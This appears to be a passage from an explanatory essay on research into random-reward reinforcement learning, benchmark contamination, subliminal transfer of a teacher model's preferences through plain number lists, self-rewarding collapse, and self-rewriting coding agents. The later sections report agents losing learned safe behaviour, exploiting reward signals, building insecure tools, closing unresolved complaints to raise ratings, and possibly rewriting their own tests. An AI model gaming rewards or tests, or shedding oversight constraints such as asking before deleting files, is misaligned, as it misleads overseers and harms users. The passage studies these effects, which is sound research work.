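Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got different results with the same model in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs are better evidence than the calculation. With random rewards, the ordinary part averages out to zero, so even a much smaller correction could matter if it kept the same direction for hundreds of steps.

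Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of a group's G answers are correct, random rewards cost those answers an average of

n(G − n)/G

of the total advantage that true rewards would have given them. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. In every case, the loss equals the whole advantage, so correct answers gain nothing on average. The formula may help explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less than a middling one's, but it doesn't explain why they rise. Still, the researchers did show that the effect is not confined to Qwen. A stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of a reasoning system, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its training became unstable.

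### Whether the model had seen the test

Wu and colleagues found a simpler source for some of the gains, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data most likely included many MATH-500 problems with their solutions. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set.

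If so, random rewards may have made the model better at recalling stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which the training makes a model retrieve answers instead of reasoning. Wu and colleagues also found that part of the apparent gain came from the model adjusting to the chat format they used for the problems. Without that format, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one.

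To rule out the possibility that Qwen had memorized the answers, one experiment used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

Mao and colleagues later found that random rewards also produced gains on newly generated problems, so contaminated tests can't be the whole explanation. They trained saved copies from different stages of an OLMo2 model's development. A copy from the end of general pretraining, which started at 2.5%, gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later copy, which had begun training on selected, more task-focused material, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. The effect was erratic. Four of that copy's eight runs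 reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Of the twelve copies from this later stage, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8.

Mao and colleagues then trained the two copies on exactly the same stored answers, with the same random rewards.

| Which copy wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
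| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more from both sets of answers. Since both copies had the same training material, the difference must come from the networks themselves. The wording of the prompt also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

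We should treat the best runs with caution, because selecting them reintroduces an evaluator. Someone who trains eight models on random rewards and keeps the one with the highest test score has used the answer key, and that choice can supply up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the answers. Averages avoid this problem because they include every run.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as still unsettled, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. In all the competing explanations, the improvement comes from what the starting model had already learned, and the rewards need not contain information about the answers. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that even large gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

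These experiments measured skill in mathematics and, in Mao and colleagues' case, in programming and looking up facts. They didn't test for new goals. But if training on random rewards can strengthen a useful habit, it could presumably strengthen a harmful one too, since the rewards don't depend on which kind it is.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mention them, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with several open models.

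Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction. They then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

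Nief and colleagues found that a student model whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training in the standard set-up. The teacher's preference can also affect the student's style. One student whose teacher preferred cats replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

A network with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose a + b determines its output when it continues a list of numbers, and b alone determines its preference for wolves. Teacher and student both start with a = b = 0, and then something raises the teacher's b to 1. The teacher's output on number lists is now 1, so the student trains until its output is also 1. The student's two parameters have the same gradient, so both end at 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's preference for wolves from data about numbers.

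A student with a different structure might gain nothing. If its number output used a third parameter, c, instead of b, the student could match the teacher's numbers perfectly without changing b.

The same idea works for a network of any size, as long as the teacher and student start out the same and the changes are small. Let δ be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the outputs the student will imitate. The teacher's outputs change by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

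δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject can therefore move the student towards the teacher's parameters but, to this approximation, never away from them. The movement may be too small to matter. The calculation is also only a rough guide to these experiments, in which the teacher's preference came from its instructions and not from changed parameters.

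### Why the numbers must carry the preference

Let T be the animal in the teacher's instruction, D the numbers it writes and S the trained student. The student has no access to the instruction except through the numbers, so

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D).

If the numbers contained no information about the animal, the student could not learn which animal it was. We could check this by choosing the animal at random after the teacher had written the numbers. A student that matched the chosen animal more often than chance would contradict the theorem.

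People can't see the information because so little of it is needed. A three-digit number has 900 possible values, or nearly 10 bits. Even with only one number each, 10,000 examples could carry about 98,000 bits. Picking one animal out of sixteen takes 4 bits, so each example would need to supply only 0.0004 bits on average. Removing every word from the data doesn't remove a statistical pattern this faint. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the pattern lies at the points where teacher and student would predict different tokens. When they excluded those points from training, the effect disappeared.

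The student's own network also contributes, because the pattern in the digits has to change what it writes about animals. Similarly, the coded note in the earlier case revealed a digit of the target only when combined with a coin. The preference originally comes from the instruction, but the student may need both the numbers and a suitable network to acquire it. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

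They also found that the effect depends heavily on how the students are fine-tuned. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a restricted adjustment to them. The adjustment's rank limits how many independent directions it can take. With the standard prompt, students mentioned wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

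The small network suggests one reason why adjusting more parameters might weaken the effect. If nine parameters affected only the numbers and a tenth affected both the numbers and the preference for wolves, training would spread the change over all ten, and the student's preference for wolves would rise by only 0.1.

The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation.

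| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Highest share of answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen..." | None | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | The same | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | "You are Qwen..." | 1.0% |

A student could thus seem to have a strong preference under one prompt and almost none under another. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to how the student processed the name in the prompt. When they applied the learned adjustment only at the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles. The effect also depended on chance, mainly through the random seed the teacher used to write the numbers and much less through the seed used to train the student.

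Subliminal learning comes closer to transferring a goal than training on random rewards does, because the student acquires a preference. But the test measures which animals the student mentions, not whether it would choose actions to benefit wolves. A preference that disappears when the prompt changes is also unlikely to be a final goal.

### Models that grade their own answers

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training it, then rewarded it for giving the most common one. Training the model on its own answers in this way raised its score by 27.1 points, almost as much as rewarding correct answers did.

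Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and makes scattered mistakes, none of them in more than 10% of its answers. The most common of 64 answers is then almost certain to be correct, and training towards it could bring the model close to 100%. Now suppose the model is right 30% of the time but makes one particular mistake 40% of the time. That mistake will be the most common answer about four times in five, and training towards it will make the correct answer rarer. The most common answer depends only on the model, the problem and chance, so it can't show which of the two situations the model is in.

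*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied methods that reward a model based on its own outputs, such as its confidence. It found that they all sharpen the model's existing preferences, making likely answers even more likely. This helps at first if the model's confident answers tend to be right. With further training, every method eventually collapsed, and adjusting the settings did not prevent this. The number of training steps before the collapse usefully indicated how much the starting model already knew.

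Chen and colleagues similarly found that the effect depends on how hard the problems are. Training that makes a model more certain can help a strong model on easy problems, but it may lead a weaker model to settle on wrong answers to hard ones.

A closed process doesn't have to end in collapse. AlphaZero also trained without human labels, but its program could determine the winner of each game exactly, so its evaluator didn't get worse when the network made mistakes. Some problems in mathematics and programming have a similar advantage because answers are much easier to check than to find. The check adds no Shannon information, but it can make the answer accessible, as with the prime factors behind RSA encryption. The 2026 study has preliminary evidence that rewards based on such checks may avoid the limit.

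Outside rewards can also do more than sharpen existing abilities. On Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the same model before that training. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, also trained with correct rewards, did not, so a good evaluator doesn't guarantee this result.

These studies of self-training measured abilities. An agent that used self-training to choose its own goal would resemble the earlier agent that scored the four open goals by a rule in its own program. Unless its leanings already reflected the target, it would become more certain of its choice but no more likely to be right.

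### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would increase its expected utility. Useful proofs are very hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduces a system of coding agents that replaces the proof with trial and error. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, has them modify their own code, and keeps only some of the resulting agents for later rounds. The archive lets it return to an older agent if a promising line of changes stops improving.

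Researchers have since varied the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by estimating how productive all of an agent's descendants will be. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem. The Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also change the procedure they use to make changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with performance gains in more than one field.

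All this fits the earlier account of search, with the language model that writes the changes as the generator and the tests as the evaluator. Suppose a system tries 100 new agents on 200 programming tasks each and receives only the number of tasks each agent completes. Each score has 201 possible values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits, and the 100 scores together carry at most about 770. The new code could be far longer than that, in which case most of its content would come from what the language model learned in training, and the scores would select among the model's suggestions. If the agents can also read the tasks and error messages, those observations can supply much more information. As in any search, an agent may raise its score by exploiting flaws in the tests.

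Better programming is a gain in ability. An agent's code in the Darwin Gödel Machine might come to include a new goal, but the agents can't change how the system decides which agents to keep in the archive and which to use as parents.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow, and found harmful side effects, which it calls misevolution, even in agents built on leading language models. Some agents lost part of the safe behaviour they had learned in earlier training, some began to exploit their reward signals while in use, and some created or reused insecure tools. Instructions designed to prevent these problems helped only partly.

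The bounds on search help explain how safe behaviour can disappear without anyone selecting against it. Suppose an agent's code tells it to ask before deleting files, and the tests measure only how many tasks it completes. If asking doesn't affect the score, the test results provide no information about whether to keep the instruction. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of removing the instruction by accident, the instruction has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If asking takes time and lowers the score, the tests will favour agents that don't ask. A test that checks for the instruction after every rewrite would prevent both kinds of loss.

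Neither kind of loss has to involve a new final goal. An agent that stops asking may still want only to complete its tasks, but have lost a constraint on how it does so. Suppose another agent remembers that customers give it high ratings when it closes complaints quickly, and starts closing complaints it hasn't resolved. It may have come to value ratings for their own sake, or wrongly concluded that fast service is what customers need. To find out, we could show it evidence that customers whose complaints it closed were still unhappy. If it wanted to help them and had only misread the ratings, it should change its behaviour.

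An agent that could also rewrite its tests might replace them with its own judgement, and would then be in the same position as the model that writes its own answer key.
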